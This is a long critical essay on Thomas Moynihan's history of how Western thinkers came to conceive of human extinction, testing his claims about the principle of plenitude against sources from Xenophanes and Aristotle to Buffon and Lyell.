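# Thomas Moynihan on the principle of plenitude and why human extinction was once unthinkable

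## What Moynihan claims and what would refute it

Scientists and philosophers now study human extinction as a real possibility. They call the dangers that might cause it existential risks, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. Historians of ideas ask when people first supposed that humanity could die out, and what they had believed until then.

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, argues that until the eighteenth century almost no one in the Western tradition could conceive of humanity vanishing for good and for no reason. He developed the argument in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019); in a *Futures* article, *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020); and in a book for a wider readership, *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020).

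On Moynihan's account, the main obstacle to imagining human extinction was the principle of plenitude, the belief that whatever can happen does happen at some point. The American philosopher Arthur Lovejoy named the principle in 1936 and traced it from Plato to the Romantics in *The Great Chain of Being*. His title refers to an old picture of nature as an unbroken ladder of kinds, from God at the top through angels, humans, animals and plants down to minerals. In an essay for the magazine *Tank*, Moynihan calls plenitude "a frequently unacknowledged assumption" of much Western philosophy. His argument is hard to test partly because many people who relied on the principle never stated it.

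### Four periods

In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), a timeline adapted from the book, Moynihan divides the history into four periods and calls the first, from prehistory to 1600, "indestructible value". People then drew no clear line between ethics and physics. They thought goodness was built into nature, and they expected nature to restore whatever it lost. Plato, for instance, described cataclysms that had wiped out earlier humanities, but he placed them in an endless cycle of loss and return. Moynihan has since renamed the period "invariable value", at the suggestion of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, because people believed that the total good in the universe could neither fall nor rise, and the old name covered only the first of these beliefs.

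The years from 1600 to 1800 are the period of "cosmic nonchalance". Astronomers had turned the Earth into one planet among many, and educated Europeans generally presumed that human-like beings lived on the others. They accepted that suns and planets perish, but thought another populated world would replace each one that died, so the universe would lose nothing if this one ended. The next period is "cosmic loneliness" (1800 to 1950), when people came to see most of the universe as hostile to life. The last is "astronomical value" (since about 1950), when nuclear weapons made extinction a policy concern.

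The boundaries of Moynihan's periods are loose. He dates the first speculations about human extinction as a natural event to the 1750s, and he credits Baron d'Holbach, a French materialist of the 1770s, with writing that our species would disappear irreversibly if the Earth did. Both fall well inside the period of nonchalance, so 1800 is roughly when the idea spread, some decades after it first appeared.

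### What counts as extinction

Moynihan uses "extinction" to mean more than the death of every human being. The loss must be permanent, with no rebirth in a later age and no second humanity on another planet. It must be meaningless, completing no divine plan and teaching no lesson. And the physical universe must carry on without us, aimlessly, as it would after the loss of any other species. Moynihan allows that some traditions contain one or another of these elements, but he has not found all three together in any older mythology or religion that he knows. An ancient text with only two of them would therefore not refute his claim as he frames it.

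Much depends on the definition, including which work counts as the first depiction of an existential catastrophe. In Moynihan's timeline, the French writer Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published the first fiction about a "last man" in 1805. But Moynihan considers Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe, because in it a plague kills humanity and the rest of nature goes on living. If the definition didn't require the world to continue, Grainville's book would be first, two decades earlier.

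The requirement of meaninglessness is more troublesome because it is a judgement on the event, whereas permanence and a surviving universe are facts about it. Suppose that two people in 1400 had both predicted that every human would be dead forever while the stars still shone, but one of them saw God's justice in it. On Moynihan's definition, only the other had thought of extinction. Someone who believes that God governs the world towards a good end will fail this test almost automatically, whatever he imagines. So it is not very surprising that medieval Christians did not conceive of extinction in the full sense. It would be more informative to learn whether any of them conceived of the permanent loss alone.

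### Unthought, unthinkable or dismissed

Moynihan's wording moves between three claims of different strength. They need different evidence, and different discoveries would refute them.

| Claim about people before the eighteenth century | What would support it | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Unthought:** they did not think of extinction | Silence in a reasonably full record | Any earlier text that raises the idea, even to deny it |
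| **Unthinkable:** they could not think of it | Silence, plus proof that they lacked some concept the idea requires | The same text, or proof that they had the concept |
| **Dismissed:** they could think of it but had reason to reject it | Texts that raise the idea and reject it because of plenitude or a similar belief | Writers who held that belief and took extinction seriously anyway |

Moynihan usually asserts that extinction was unthinkable. In the introduction to his timeline, he writes that the idea "did not, and could not, exist" until a few centuries ago, and under Plato's name he adds that "permanent extinction is unthinkable". In the opening of his book, which Urbanomic has posted as *X-Risk, 7–12*, he writes that the idea remained "entirely unavailable" for the greater part of our existence as a species. He makes this claim deliberately, since he thinks part of a historian's job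 is to look past what nobody happened to think and find what nobody could have thought.

By contrast, Moynihan describes writers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries who had seen the evidence that suns die and wanted an "excuse to ignore the observational evidence" of a universe perishing for no reason. People need an excuse to ignore something only if they have noticed it, so these writers had at least the materials for the idea of extinction. A belief about other worlds gave them grounds to set it aside. Moynihan is therefore claiming that they dismissed extinction, which is incompatible with the claim that they could not think of it.

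Moynihan could reply that human extinction was unthinkable before 1600 and dismissed afterwards, but his own timeline makes this hard to maintain. He labels the earlier period "no ability to think of a possible world without minds". Yet he describes theologians around 1300, such as William of Ockham, conducting thought experiments about a world with no human minds and concluding that God would never bring it about. Ockham could therefore think of such a world and had a reason to dismiss it. This exception doesn't refute Moynihan's larger story, but it suggests that "unthinkable" is too strong a word for at least the last three centuries of the period.

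"Unthinkable" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that people lacked the idea of human extinction or that they had the idea and judged it absurd. A writer in Salon (2023) illustrates the Christian view by saying that asking whether humanity could go extinct would have been like asking whether circles can have corners. Christians held that humans are immortal, so "human extinction" would have struck them as a contradiction in terms. But anyone who answers that circles have no corners has understood the question, so the comparison describes people who had the idea and judged it absurd. Using the same word for both cases makes it easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

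Moynihan restated the claim more mildly in a 2025 interview, RNZ's *Thomas Moynihan*, saying that no one in the ancient world "had quite yet noticed" that the human future might differ drastically from the past. He attributed this to a short historical record and a pace of change too slow to see within a lifetime. This explanation doesn't involve plenitude, and it makes the idea unthought rather than unthinkable. I don't read it as a retreat, since the interview was mostly about technology and collective intelligence, and Moynihan had accepted slow change as a partial explanation years before. But it does offer a rival explanation, because if people failed to imagine a radically different future only because they had never seen one, some of the silence in the old texts can be explained without metaphysics.

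### Reading for what goes unsaid

Few authors state their background assumptions, so Moynihan has to infer them. He interprets a sentence about the end of humanity in light of the author's other beliefs. An author may write that mankind will perish and then mention, fifty pages later, that people live on other worlds. A modern reader who saw only the first statement would misunderstand it. Moynihan calls such passages false friends. He can search digitised texts from recent centuries for "extinction" and related words, but he has to pick through older texts.

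Moynihan compares the result with palaeontology. Most animals left no fossils, but palaeontologists can still make out the broad course of life from the few that did. They also assume that the oldest known fossil of a species almost never comes from its earliest member, because of a sampling bias known as the Signor–Lipps effect. Moynihan applies the same caution to texts. He expects to find only the rough period in which an idea became common, not the first person who had it.

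The comparison is fair up to a point, but correcting for lost records can only make an idea older than its earliest surviving record, and that includes the idea of extinction. Moynihan's account could survive an error of fifty or a hundred years, but not one of two thousand, and the record from antiquity is very thin. Unlike fossils, ancient books mostly survive where later people chose to copy them. Epicurus, a materialist who taught in Athens around 300 BC that worlds form and fall apart, wrote *On Nature* in thirty-seven books, of which only fragments remain, from charred rolls at Herculaneum. In his surviving letters he describes innumerable worlds, so the lost books would probably have fitted Moynihan's account, though nobody can check.

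Moynihan acknowledges other limits. *X-Risk* deals mainly with Western sources, because he cannot read the languages of most other traditions and less scholarship on them is available in English. He reads Greek authors in translation and relies on specialists to point out what the translations obscure. The authors whose work survives were a tiny elite, and he supposes that most other people lived too close to subsistence to think much about metaphysics or other planets. He may be right, but this is a guess about people who left no writings, so it cannot support a claim about what everyone could think. The claim that extinction was unthinkable is safest when limited to literate authors whose works survive. Moynihan advises readers to distrust intellectual history about as much as they distrust moral philosophy, since both lack the shared methods for correcting errors that the sciences have.

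### An Ord in 300 BC

Moynihan would change his mind if someone found a writer from 300 BC who had anything as insightful or detailed to say about humanity's future as Toby Ord. He takes the idea for this test from the biologist J.B.S. Haldane, who replied "a Precambrian rabbit" when asked what would shake his confidence in evolution. Moynihan admits that his test sets the goalposts very wide.

Looking for an ancient Ord is a poor test of Moynihan's claim about extinction. Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), has put the chance that humanity will not survive the century at about one in six, according to RNZ. An estimate like that depends on probability theory, geology, astronomy and some knowledge of nuclear weapons and modern biology, none of which anyone had in 300 BC. There would have been no ancient Ord whether or not the Greeks believed in plenitude, so his absence is not evidence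 of what plenitude prevented. The test is reasonable for the purpose Moynihan proposed it for, which was to check the general shape of his history, in which insight into the human future accumulates slowly and late. But a less extreme anachronism would also count against him, just as a Precambrian trout would have been as much of a problem for Haldane as a rabbit.

The basic idea of extinction can be stated in words the ancient Greeks had: "One day all people everywhere will be dead, none will ever live again, and the sky will go on turning." A fair test would be to look for an early author who wrote something like this and did not promise elsewhere that humans would return. An author who raised the idea only to deny it would also count, at least against the claim that no one could think it.

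Two ancient views come close to being counterexamples. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) distinguishes "demographic extinction", in which our species disappears entirely but perhaps not forever, from "terminal extinction", in which it never comes back. The early Greek philosopher Xenophanes believed in demographic extinction, with all humans vanishing from the Earth at some point and returning as the cosmic cycle proceeds. The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote a book on comets that, as nescio13 (2026) points out in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, belongs to the scientific tradition of the Stoics, who thought the solar system was unstable and expected worlds to end in catastrophe again and again.

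Neither Xenophanes nor the Stoics meet even the lower bar, which supports Moynihan but also narrows what he has to explain. Xenophanes could picture an Earth without people, and the Stoics had physical reasons to expect the destruction of their world, but neither considered that the loss might be final.

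## How the principle of plenitude rules out permanent loss

Xenophanes and the Stoics expected humanity to disappear and then come back. Only some versions of the principle of plenitude could give them a reason to expect the return. Moynihan distinguishes three versions of increasing strength in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*. Let *p* stand for any kind of thing or event, and let *p(t)* mean that *p* is happening at time *t*.

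| Version | What it asserts | Result when p is "humans exist" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One-time plenitude** | If p is possible, then p(t) for at least one time t | Humans exist at some time, and today is enough |
| **Recurrent plenitude** | If p is possible, then after any time t there is a later time u with p(u) | Humans may disappear, but they always return |
| **Constant plenitude** | If p is possible, then p(t) for every time t | Humans never disappear at all |

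One-time plenitude doesn't rule out extinction. Humans exist now, so the possibility of humans has already been realized, and the principle doesn't require it to be realized again. The principle can even be used against Moynihan, because if the permanent loss of humanity is possible, one-time plenitude implies that it will happen at some point. The conclusion that humanity cannot be lost for good requires at least recurrent plenitude.

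Some of the evidence for plenitude supports only the one-time version. Moynihan quotes René Descartes's claim that matter "takes on successively all the forms of which it is capable". A universe could do that by passing through its human stage once and never again.

Moynihan argues from one-time to recurrent plenitude using the frequency view of possibility, on which "possible" means "happens at some time". He reasons that "some time" includes the future as well as the past, so people who held this view could rely on humanity happening again at some distant date. But "some time" also includes the present, so humanity's existence now is enough to make it possible, and the view doesn't require it to happen again.

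In *Kant on "The Great Chain of Being"*, the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka states the principle more carefully, as the claim that no possibility can remain unfulfilled through an infinity of time. Suppose the last human dies and time goes on forever. If humans are still possible, they must eventually return. The same reasoning applies each time they disappear again.

This derivation also assumes that the future is endless and that possibilities don't expire. Not everyone in antiquity would have granted the second assumption. Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician of about 300 BC, defined the possible as what either is or will be. His definition allows for permanent loss, because humans would stop being possible when the last one died, and their extinction would leave no possibility unfulfilled. Moynihan says believers in plenitude thought that whatever is achievable now will always be achievable,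 but he adds that not all of them held every such belief.

The argument also depends on what p can be. The historian of logic Simo Knuuttila writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Modality* (1999) that ancient philosophers mostly applied the principle to kinds of things. The principle covers humans if "human" names a form that matter can take on repeatedly. But if the word names a single family of creatures with a single history, human extinction is more like the death of a person, and a principle about kinds doesn't guarantee a replacement.

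### Aristotle's argument from endless time

Moynihan finds another argument in Aristotle, which starts from the past:

1. Time had no beginning.
2. In an endless past, everything possible has already happened.
3. So if a species could be lost for good, it would be gone by now.
4. The species is still here.
5. So it cannot be lost for good.

As evidence, Moynihan quotes Aristotle's *On the Heavens*: "Anything then which always exists is absolutely imperishable." In context, the line is about the heavens, not species. Aristotle is asking whether the heavens had a beginning and whether they will end, and he is arguing against Plato's view that they came into being but will last forever. He supposes that something that exists for an infinite time is also capable of not existing. Since it exists at every time, it could only fail to exist at a time when it also exists. That is a contradiction,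 so it has no such capacity. The contradiction doesn't arise for perishable things, such as Aristotle's example of "you", who exist now but one day will not.

The quoted line therefore applies to whatever has always existed, but it doesn't establish which things those are. Moynihan's fourth step is only that the species exists now, which would also be true of a species that had appeared recently and had little time to be lost. The argument works only if species have always existed.

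Other passages in Aristotle can supply that premise. At the end of the same chapter, he denies that anything which "has always hitherto existed" could be destroyed, and in *On the Generation of Animals* he holds that there are always humans, animals and plants, although each individual dies. Together, these passages come close to the argument Moynihan describes. Moynihan's reconstruction is reasonable, but the line he quotes doesn't establish the argument on its own.

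### Did Aristotle believe in plenitude?

An interviewer for 80,000 Hours asked Moynihan whether anyone disputed this picture of the past. He replied that among people who had looked into it there "isn't any dispute" that plenitude was the major way of interpreting the world until at least the late Middle Ages, and he cited Hintikka, who began the modern research on the subject. But Lovejoy, who named the principle, thought Aristotle had rejected it, citing a remark in the *Metaphysics* that what is possible need not actually exist. Hintikka thought Lovejoy had got Plato and Aristotle "neatly upside down". His *Aristotelian Infinity* refers to an earlier paper in which he had argued that Aristotle accepted the principle in some form.

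The best evidence against Hintikka is Aristotle's example in *On Interpretation* of a cloak that could be cut up but will in fact wear out first. Cutting it up is therefore a possibility that is never realized. Derek von Barandy (2013) explains the problem in *How to Save Aristotle from Modal Collapse*. If the cloak wears out on a given date, then the statement that it wears out on that date is true at all times. If whatever is true at all times is necessary, the cloak could never have been cut up.

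Von Barandy's solution is to limit Aristotle's claims about eternity and necessity to things that are eternal by nature, such as the Sun and the Moon. On this reading, cloaks and sea battles can have possibilities that are never realised, so Aristotle denies plenitude. Von Barandy reports that Hintikka was eventually willing to call Aristotle inconsistent.

The cloak example matters less to the argument about human extinction than it might seem to, because Moynihan needs only two claims, that eternal things cannot perish and that humankind is eternal. An Aristotelian could accept both without believing that every possibility comes about, and so could still believe that a cloak might have been cut up. Scholars do disagree about how far Aristotle relied on the frequency model, and Knuuttila, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists six books with different views. He also notes that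 Aristotle never defined possibility in that way, and that in one work Aristotle allows that a thing may always have a property without having it necessarily.

### A good God leaves no gaps

The argument from endless time was of little use to Christians, because they believed that the world had a beginning. The past might therefore have been too short for everything possible to happen. Aristotle also argues in *On the Heavens* that anything that came into being can be destroyed. Someone who accepted this and believed that God had created Adam would have to conclude that humanity could perish.

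Christians could argue from God's goodness instead, and for this they had a model in Plato. In the *Timaeus* a divine craftsman makes the world, and because he is free of jealousy he puts into it everything he can. Moynihan concedes that Plato never commits himself to plenitude explicitly, and that specialists still debate whether Plato allowed for forms with no instances. But the idea was easy to transfer to a Christian creator, and with the great chain of being it yields an argument about species:

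1. God is perfectly good and begrudges nothing.
2. A world containing every possible kind of creature is better than one with a gap in it.
3. So God made every possible kind.
4. If a kind died out, it would leave a gap.
5. God would not allow later a gap that he refused to leave at the creation.

The fifth step is the weak point. A species that lived for a thousand years and then vanished still has its place in the complete history of the world. A generous God has reason to give every kind some time, but not necessarily the same time. The argument therefore needs a premise about perfection at each moment. According to Moynihan, the fourteenth-century philosopher Nicholas of Autrecourt had one. He held that the world is equally perfect at all times, because any variation would bring imperfection into God's creation. If perfection requires a full chain, and the world is always perfect, then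 no link can ever be missing.

Philosophers also used the chain to explain evil. In a 1755 passage that Hintikka quotes, the young Immanuel Kant argued that God had allowed things that contain more bad than good so that even the lower grades of goodness would exist. On this view, a creature is secure as long as it adds something that nothing else does, even if it isn't especially valuable.

### Why "invariable" is the better word

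Autrecourt's premise concerns the goodness of the whole, and older theologians had said similar things. *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a summary of Moynihan's views by the podcast Hear This Idea, quotes Augustine. Augustine accepted that the goodness of created things can increase and diminish, but he thought that an unchanging good governs them all. Moynihan reads him as saying that the variation is largely an effect of perspective, since we see only a small part of the whole.

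Moynihan also cites Thomas Aquinas, who held that God could not have made this world better without making a different world. This claim is weaker than Autrecourt's. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas adds that God could make other things, and that the result would be a different and better universe. He thought this world had a fixed order, but not that it exhausted what God could do.

Moynihan's old name for this group of beliefs, "indestructible value", implied only a lower limit on the total amount of good. His new name, "invariable value", implies an upper limit too. Aristotle, for example, thought that people had perfected the arts and sciences and lost them again infinitely many times, so his own generation could at best regain an earlier peak. Machiavelli noticed that new discoveries are puzzling if the past is eternal, because people should have made them all long ago. According to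 Moynihan, he still believed the past was eternal and concluded that something must regularly cut progress short.

The ceiling on achievement matters because much of what people now fear losing through extinction lies in the future, in the generations who would never be born and what they might have achieved. If no age can surpass the best of the past, there is much less to lose.

But a constant total doesn't guarantee that humans will survive. Around 1800 the English theologian William Paley defended mice and mosquitoes by arguing that they live where humans don't, which keeps the value in the world from falling below a certain level. Someone who took this view could accept human extinction calmly, as long as enough other animals replaced us. Moynihan treats invariable value and the great chain together, but only the great chain makes extinction impossible, because it holds that no kind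 of creature can be lost. Invariable value only gives people a reason to dismiss extinction as unimportant.

### Possible without ever happening

According to Moynihan, people could give up the principle of plenitude only once they had a different idea of possibility. On the logical view, an event is possible if it involves no contradiction, whether or not it ever happens. Extinction can then be a risk, something that could happen but that people might avoid forever. Under one-time plenitude, people could not avoid extinction forever if it were possible, because every genuine possibility comes true.

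The Persian theologian al-Ghazali (c. 1056–1111) used a view of this kind against the philosopher Avicenna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Ghazali* (2007) explains their disagreement with the example of fire and cotton. For Avicenna, fire necessarily burns cotton, because it always has and always will. Al-Ghazali agreed that it always will, but denied that the connection was necessary, because he could conceive of a world where cotton doesn't burn and believed God could have chosen to create it. His teacher al-Juwayni had similarly argued that anyone who looks at a building knows straight away that it might never have been built.

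Al-Ghazali nevertheless believed that this world is the best one possible, and that "there is in possibility nothing more wondrous than what is". According to the historian Eric Ormsby, later critics complained that this restricted God's power. Al-Ghazali held this belief even though he had the logical tools to reject the argument from time, which suggests that the argument from time and the argument from goodness are independent.

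How much Christian thinkers learned from al-Ghazali is uncertain. Twelfth-century translators put only one of his books into Latin, a summary of Avicenna's philosophy. It circulated without the preface explaining that it was only a summary, so Latin readers took him for a follower of Avicenna, whom he had attacked. Akdağ, in *God's Omnipotence and Impossibility in al-Ghazālī and Thomas Aquinas*, argues that Aquinas was inspired by both men. But Christians also had their own source in Augustine, who had written that God could have done things he did not will to do.

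Knuuttila traces the change through a stock example in medieval logic, "a standing man can sit". Many logicians took this to mean that the man can sit at another time. Others, drawing on the idea of a God who chooses between alternatives, took it to mean that he could have been sitting at that very moment. Around 1300 the theologian John Duns Scotus defined contingency in this second way, calling an event contingent because "its opposite could be actual at the very moment when it occurs", not because it fails to occur at other times.

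Aristotle already had a test of logical coherence, by which a thing is possible if supposing it to be real leads to nothing impossible. Moynihan therefore goes too far when he sometimes describes the idea of logical coherence as a late medieval invention. But according to Knuuttila, Aristotle and other ancient writers lacked the idea of alternatives to the present. They imagined a possibility as coming true at some time in the one actual history.

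John Marenbon (2023), in *Medieval Modalities*, rejects Knuuttila's account altogether, denying that a frequency view gave way to one based on simultaneous alternatives. He argues that Boethius, who passed much of ancient logic on to the Middle Ages, was not misled by a frequency view when he wrote about God's foreknowledge, and that Scotus never developed a theory of alternative possible worlds.

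Moynihan has a problem whether Marenbon or Knuuttila is right. If Marenbon is right, the lack of a concept is a doubtful explanation of why nobody before 1300 thought of human extinction. If Knuuttila is right, the concept was available by about 1300, so its absence can't explain the 450 years before the first speculations about extinction as a natural event, which Moynihan dates to the 1750s. Knuuttila also finds that the frequency view lasted longer in natural philosophy than in logic, which helps Moynihan somewhat because the survival of species was a question for natural philosophers.

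Hintikka, Moynihan's main authority on antiquity, also supports him less on the later period. Hintikka thought that by the Renaissance only very wild thinkers, such as Giordano Bruno, could still uphold plenitude, because for everyone else the range of possibilities had grown faster than the known universe. He also wrote that Leibniz "emphatically rejected" the principle, whereas Moynihan lists Leibniz among those who accepted it in their own way. The two may mean different things by it. Leibniz believed that God had chosen the best of many possible worlds and left the others uncreated. This belief contradicts the frequency view but still allows confidence that a good God wastes nothing. If that confidence was the real obstacle to conceiving of extinction after 1300, new ideas in logic would not have removed it.

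### Separating fact from value

Moynihan credits David Hume and Kant with undermining that confidence by separating facts from values. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that moral writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. The argument from God's goodness moves in the opposite direction, from how bad a gap in creation would be to the conclusion that there is none. But it also depends on a link between goodness and the course of nature, and without that link, the badness of a loss is no evidence that it won't happen.

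Kant later argued that rational beings give the moral law to themselves. Moynihan sees this as a reason to care about extinction, because if morality depends on creatures who can reason, it could end when they do.

Hintikka shows that Kant's views on plenitude changed more than once. In 1755 Kant thought matter was rich enough to realise every possibility in the course of eternity. By 1763 he held that God's will only chooses among things that are already possible. In 1770 he rejected the rule that whatever exists contingently must at some time fail to exist. He argued that we may recognise that a thing is contingent by seeing it come and go, but that this isn't what makes it contingent. He thought the world was both contingent and eternal, a combination that Aristotle's argument in *On the Heavens* had ruled out. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he accepted plenitude again, but only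 for things we could experience.

Kant therefore gave up the general principle before he published his mature moral philosophy in the 1780s. That philosophy also came too late to prompt the speculations of the 1750s. Hume's *Treatise* appeared early enough, but it had few readers at first. The separation of fact from value better explains why extinction came to seem so terrible than how anyone first thought of it.

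## Why destroyed worlds and fossil species did not suggest extinction

Most writers before 1800 who described the end of a world wrote about floods, comets and dying suns, and then mentioned, often in passing, that people would arise again afterwards or already lived elsewhere. They didn't argue for this from definitions of possibility or the perfection of God's work. On either belief, the death of everyone on Earth would be only a temporary or local loss. The two beliefs were also independent, so someone who learned that the other planets were empty could still expect humanity to return here.

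### Peoples who come back

Xenophanes based his cycle on fossils, as Émile Torres explains in Salon's *We're all gonna die!*. He knew that people had found the remains of sea creatures on Malta and Paros, and he concluded that the Earth alternates between wet and dry phases. Each wet phase floods the land and kills all humans, and each dry phase brings them back. Empedocles and the Stoics proposed similar theories. Xenophanes took the fossils as evidence of where the sea had been, so they gave him no reason to ask whether those kinds of creatures still existed.

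Plato's cataclysms are weaker evidence for Moynihan than they first appear. In both the *Timaeus* and the *Laws*, floods destroy cities, skills and memory of the past, but some people survive, mostly herdsmen in the mountains, and their descendants slowly rebuild. This is good evidence that Greeks thought of civilisation as cyclical, but not that they expected humanity to reappear after extinction, because Plato never supposes that everyone has died.

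The Roman poet Lucretius, who set out Epicurus's materialism in *On the Nature of Things* in the first century BC, is the hardest ancient case for Moynihan. Lucretius thought that atoms had formed our world without any divine plan and that it would one day fall apart. He also wrote about vanished kinds of animal. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that such lines, his main example of false friends, had misled readers into taking Lucretius for an early believer in extinction. In response, he quoted other lines in which Lucretius says that nature renews one thing from another, that nothing is born unique, and that other worlds contain "many different peoples". His quotation also includes the sentence "you can have no final instance of a dying kind."

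Lucretius's lines about other worlds do support Moynihan. EpicureanFriends' *Lucretius Humphries Translation* summarizes him as arguing that other races of men exist because infinite time and space allow all natural combinations. This argument is close to the principle of plenitude and doesn't involve a god.

The other lines support Moynihan less. When Lucretius says that nature renews one thing from another, he is talking about matter, which could be conserved even if every animal died. When he says that nothing is unique, he means that every kind has many members, and he infers that there must be other earths and skies. The sentence about a final instance matches no line in that part of the poem and reads like Moynihan's own inference. Moynihan also describes the lost animals as monsters that nature had to weed out. Lucretius begins with monsters, but he then describes animals that merely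 lacked the strength, cunning or speed to protect themselves, and says that others preyed on them until their kind died out.

Lucretius therefore believed that kinds can die out, that our world will perish, and that no god intends any of it. His view falls short of extinction as Moynihan defines it only because he thought there were people elsewhere. That belief may have given an Epicurean little comfort. In his third book, Lucretius imagines that a dead man's atoms might one day come together exactly as before. He says this would not matter to the dead man, because the continuity of his memory would have been broken. If the same is true of a whole people, a second humanity would not make up for the loss of the first. Lucretius could have drawn this conclusion from his own premises, but he didn't.

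Moynihan's advice to read on for fifty pages before calling a passage modern is sound. But if the author mentions other worlds in those pages, this shows only that he thought the loss was local, not that he couldn't imagine it.

### Hooke, Halley and Le Cat

In the late seventeenth century, Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley brought natural catastrophes into the new science of the Earth. In his lectures on earthquakes, Hooke proposed that upheavals of the Earth's surface had left various species "quite lost". Moynihan considers this the first unequivocal endorsement of species extinction, though Lucretius arguably endorsed it earlier. Halley suggested that a comet could strike the Earth hard enough to destroy all life, and believed this had happened several times before the present creation.

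Neither man concluded that humanity could be lost for good. Halley's reason was moral. According to Moynihan's article in The Conversation, he held that civilisation had re-emerged after each disaster, and that only its return could justify such destruction. He similarly argued that the Earth's interior must be inhabited, because it would be unjust to leave so much of the planet unoccupied.

Hooke imagined a "preceding learned Age", before the last catastrophe, whose people might have known more than his contemporaries. Moynihan takes this to mean that humanity had been annihilated and had then reappeared. But the phrase could also describe a learned age that vanished while some unlearned people survived, as in Plato's floods. Halley is therefore better evidence for a belief that humanity returns after being annihilated.

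The French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat used the same cycle of "ruin and renovation" in his 1750 theory of the Earth, but he did not say clearly whether people would return after the next ruin. An alarmed reviewer demanded to know whether the Earth would "be re-peopled with new inhabitants". Le Cat compared himself to Galileo and Copernicus and avoided the question. He replied that there were already enough animals and men in the ground to satisfy the curiosity of the new world's inhabitants, "if there be any".

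Moynihan treats this exchange as an early sign that confidence in humanity's return was weakening, and the last four words support him. The reviewer could not have demanded an assurance that the Earth would be peopled again without imagining an Earth that stayed empty. The idea shocked him, but he understood it at once. He complained that Le Cat had departed from orthodoxy, so he may have been defending Christian teaching about the end of the world rather than any general belief about what is possible.

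### Worlds to spare

The new astronomy strengthened belief in humans elsewhere. People reasoned that the stars are suns, that they probably have planets as our sun does, and that those planets probably have people as ours does. The first two steps turned out to be correct. The third generalises from a single case, but to many people in the eighteenth century it seemed no more speculative than the others. This reasoning led to the cosmic nonchalance of Moynihan's second period.

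Moynihan's best-known example is the British astronomer Thomas Wright. The Conversation reports that Wright thought the destruction of our planet would matter as little as birthdays or deaths do on Earth. The University of Glasgow's *Thomas Wright* describes his *Original Theory* (1750) as a vision of an infinite universe with room for countless "Peopled worlds".

Wright himself was more guarded, describing only how the event might look to God. Darwin-L's *Today in the Historical Sciences* quotes him as writing that the catastrophe of a world "may possibly be no more to the great Author of Nature" than a common accident is to us. In the next passage, quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, Wright finds the idea cheerful and thinks that astronomy ought to convince people "of their immortality" and so reconcile them to the small difficulties of life. He was therefore calm both because there were plenty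 of other worlds and because he believed the people on this one had souls that would outlast it, a reason an atheist would not have had.

In a passage Moynihan read to 80,000 Hours, the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, asks whether it isn't "more worthy" to suppose that rational beings exist everywhere than to leave the universe empty apart from the Earth, in "a profound solitude" of frightful inanimate matter. Buffon argues that a universe without these beings would be horrible, but he gives no evidence that they exist.

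According to Moynihan, Buffon was already wondering in 1755 which animals would inherit the Earth after we are gone, and in 1778 he used experiments to calculate when it would become permanently uninhabitable. He accepted that humans could go extinct on Earth but rejected the idea of a universe with nobody in it.

Denis Diderot, the editor of the *Encyclopédie*, and the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace both took the end of the human race seriously, but neither thought it would be permanent. The Conversation reports that when someone asked Diderot at a dinner party in the 1760s whether humans would die out, he said yes, but added that after several million years the "biped animal who carries the name man" would arise again. In 1796 Laplace warned that the small chance of a collision with a comet adds up over long periods, but he too was confident that civilisation would re-emerge.

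### Explaining fossils away

Unlike comets that destroyed worlds, fossils were objects that anyone could pick up. Medieval writers often took them for *lusus naturae*, or jokes of nature, which Hear This Idea explains as lowly rocks leaving their proper place to imitate animals. Leonardo da Vinci was among the first in the Renaissance to argue that fossils were the remains of living things, as Xenophanes had supposed two thousand years earlier. His explanation made the problem worse, because many of the fossil shells matched no known animal.

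Around 1700, John Ray, the English naturalist who gave us the modern definition of a species, thought the missing shellfish were still alive in unexplored waters. This was reasonable at the time. Naturalists knew almost nothing about the deep sea, so their failure to find the shellfish wasn't evidence of extinction when they hadn't searched places where the animals might live.

The answer became harder to defend when people began digging up the bones of mammoths and mastodons in Siberia and America. Thomas Jefferson nevertheless maintained until the 1790s that these animals still lived in unexplored parts of North America. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* he reasoned that no race of animals had ever died out, and that no link in nature's work was weak enough to break. His appeal to the great chain of being, despite the fossils, is very clear evidence for Moynihan's account.

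The French anatomist Georges Cuvier ended this debate in the 1790s. He compared fossil bones with those of living animals and showed that the large fossil bones belonged to species that no longer existed. By 1800 he had identified 23 such species. But because fossils are evidence about the past, they could not show that these species would never return.

### Lyell and the iguanodon

Charles Lyell, the most influential British geologist of the next generation, accepted that species die out. In the 1837 edition of his *Principles of Geology*, he wrote that "species cannot be immortal, but must perish, one after another" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Sir Charles Lyell Quotes on Species*), and he saw no way to escape this conclusion. Yet in the first volume, published in 1830, he had written that "the huge iguanodon might reappear in the woods", with ichthyosaurs in the sea and pterodactyls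 among the tree-ferns.

Lyell believed that the Earth's surface is always changing but never develops in any direction, so any past combination of land, sea and temperature can recur. He thought that each species suits certain conditions and dies out when they change, and that new species suited to those conditions appear when they return. He did not yet think that new species descend from earlier ones, so in his view iguanodons could return even though none were left alive.

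The longer extract in Today in Science History shows that the sentence about the iguanodon describes what might happen in a much warmer climate, with coral reefs beyond the Arctic Circle and turtles laying eggs where walruses now sleep. In print, Lyell wrote only that the animals "might" return, but he was bolder in a private letter to Gideon Mantell, the discoverer of the iguanodon. He told Mantell that iguanodons and their relatives "must as assuredly live again" around Cuckfield in Sussex as they had done before. A local-history post by gmdavison (2021), in *1830*, reprints part of a 1975 paper in which the historian of geology Martin Rudwick quotes the letter.

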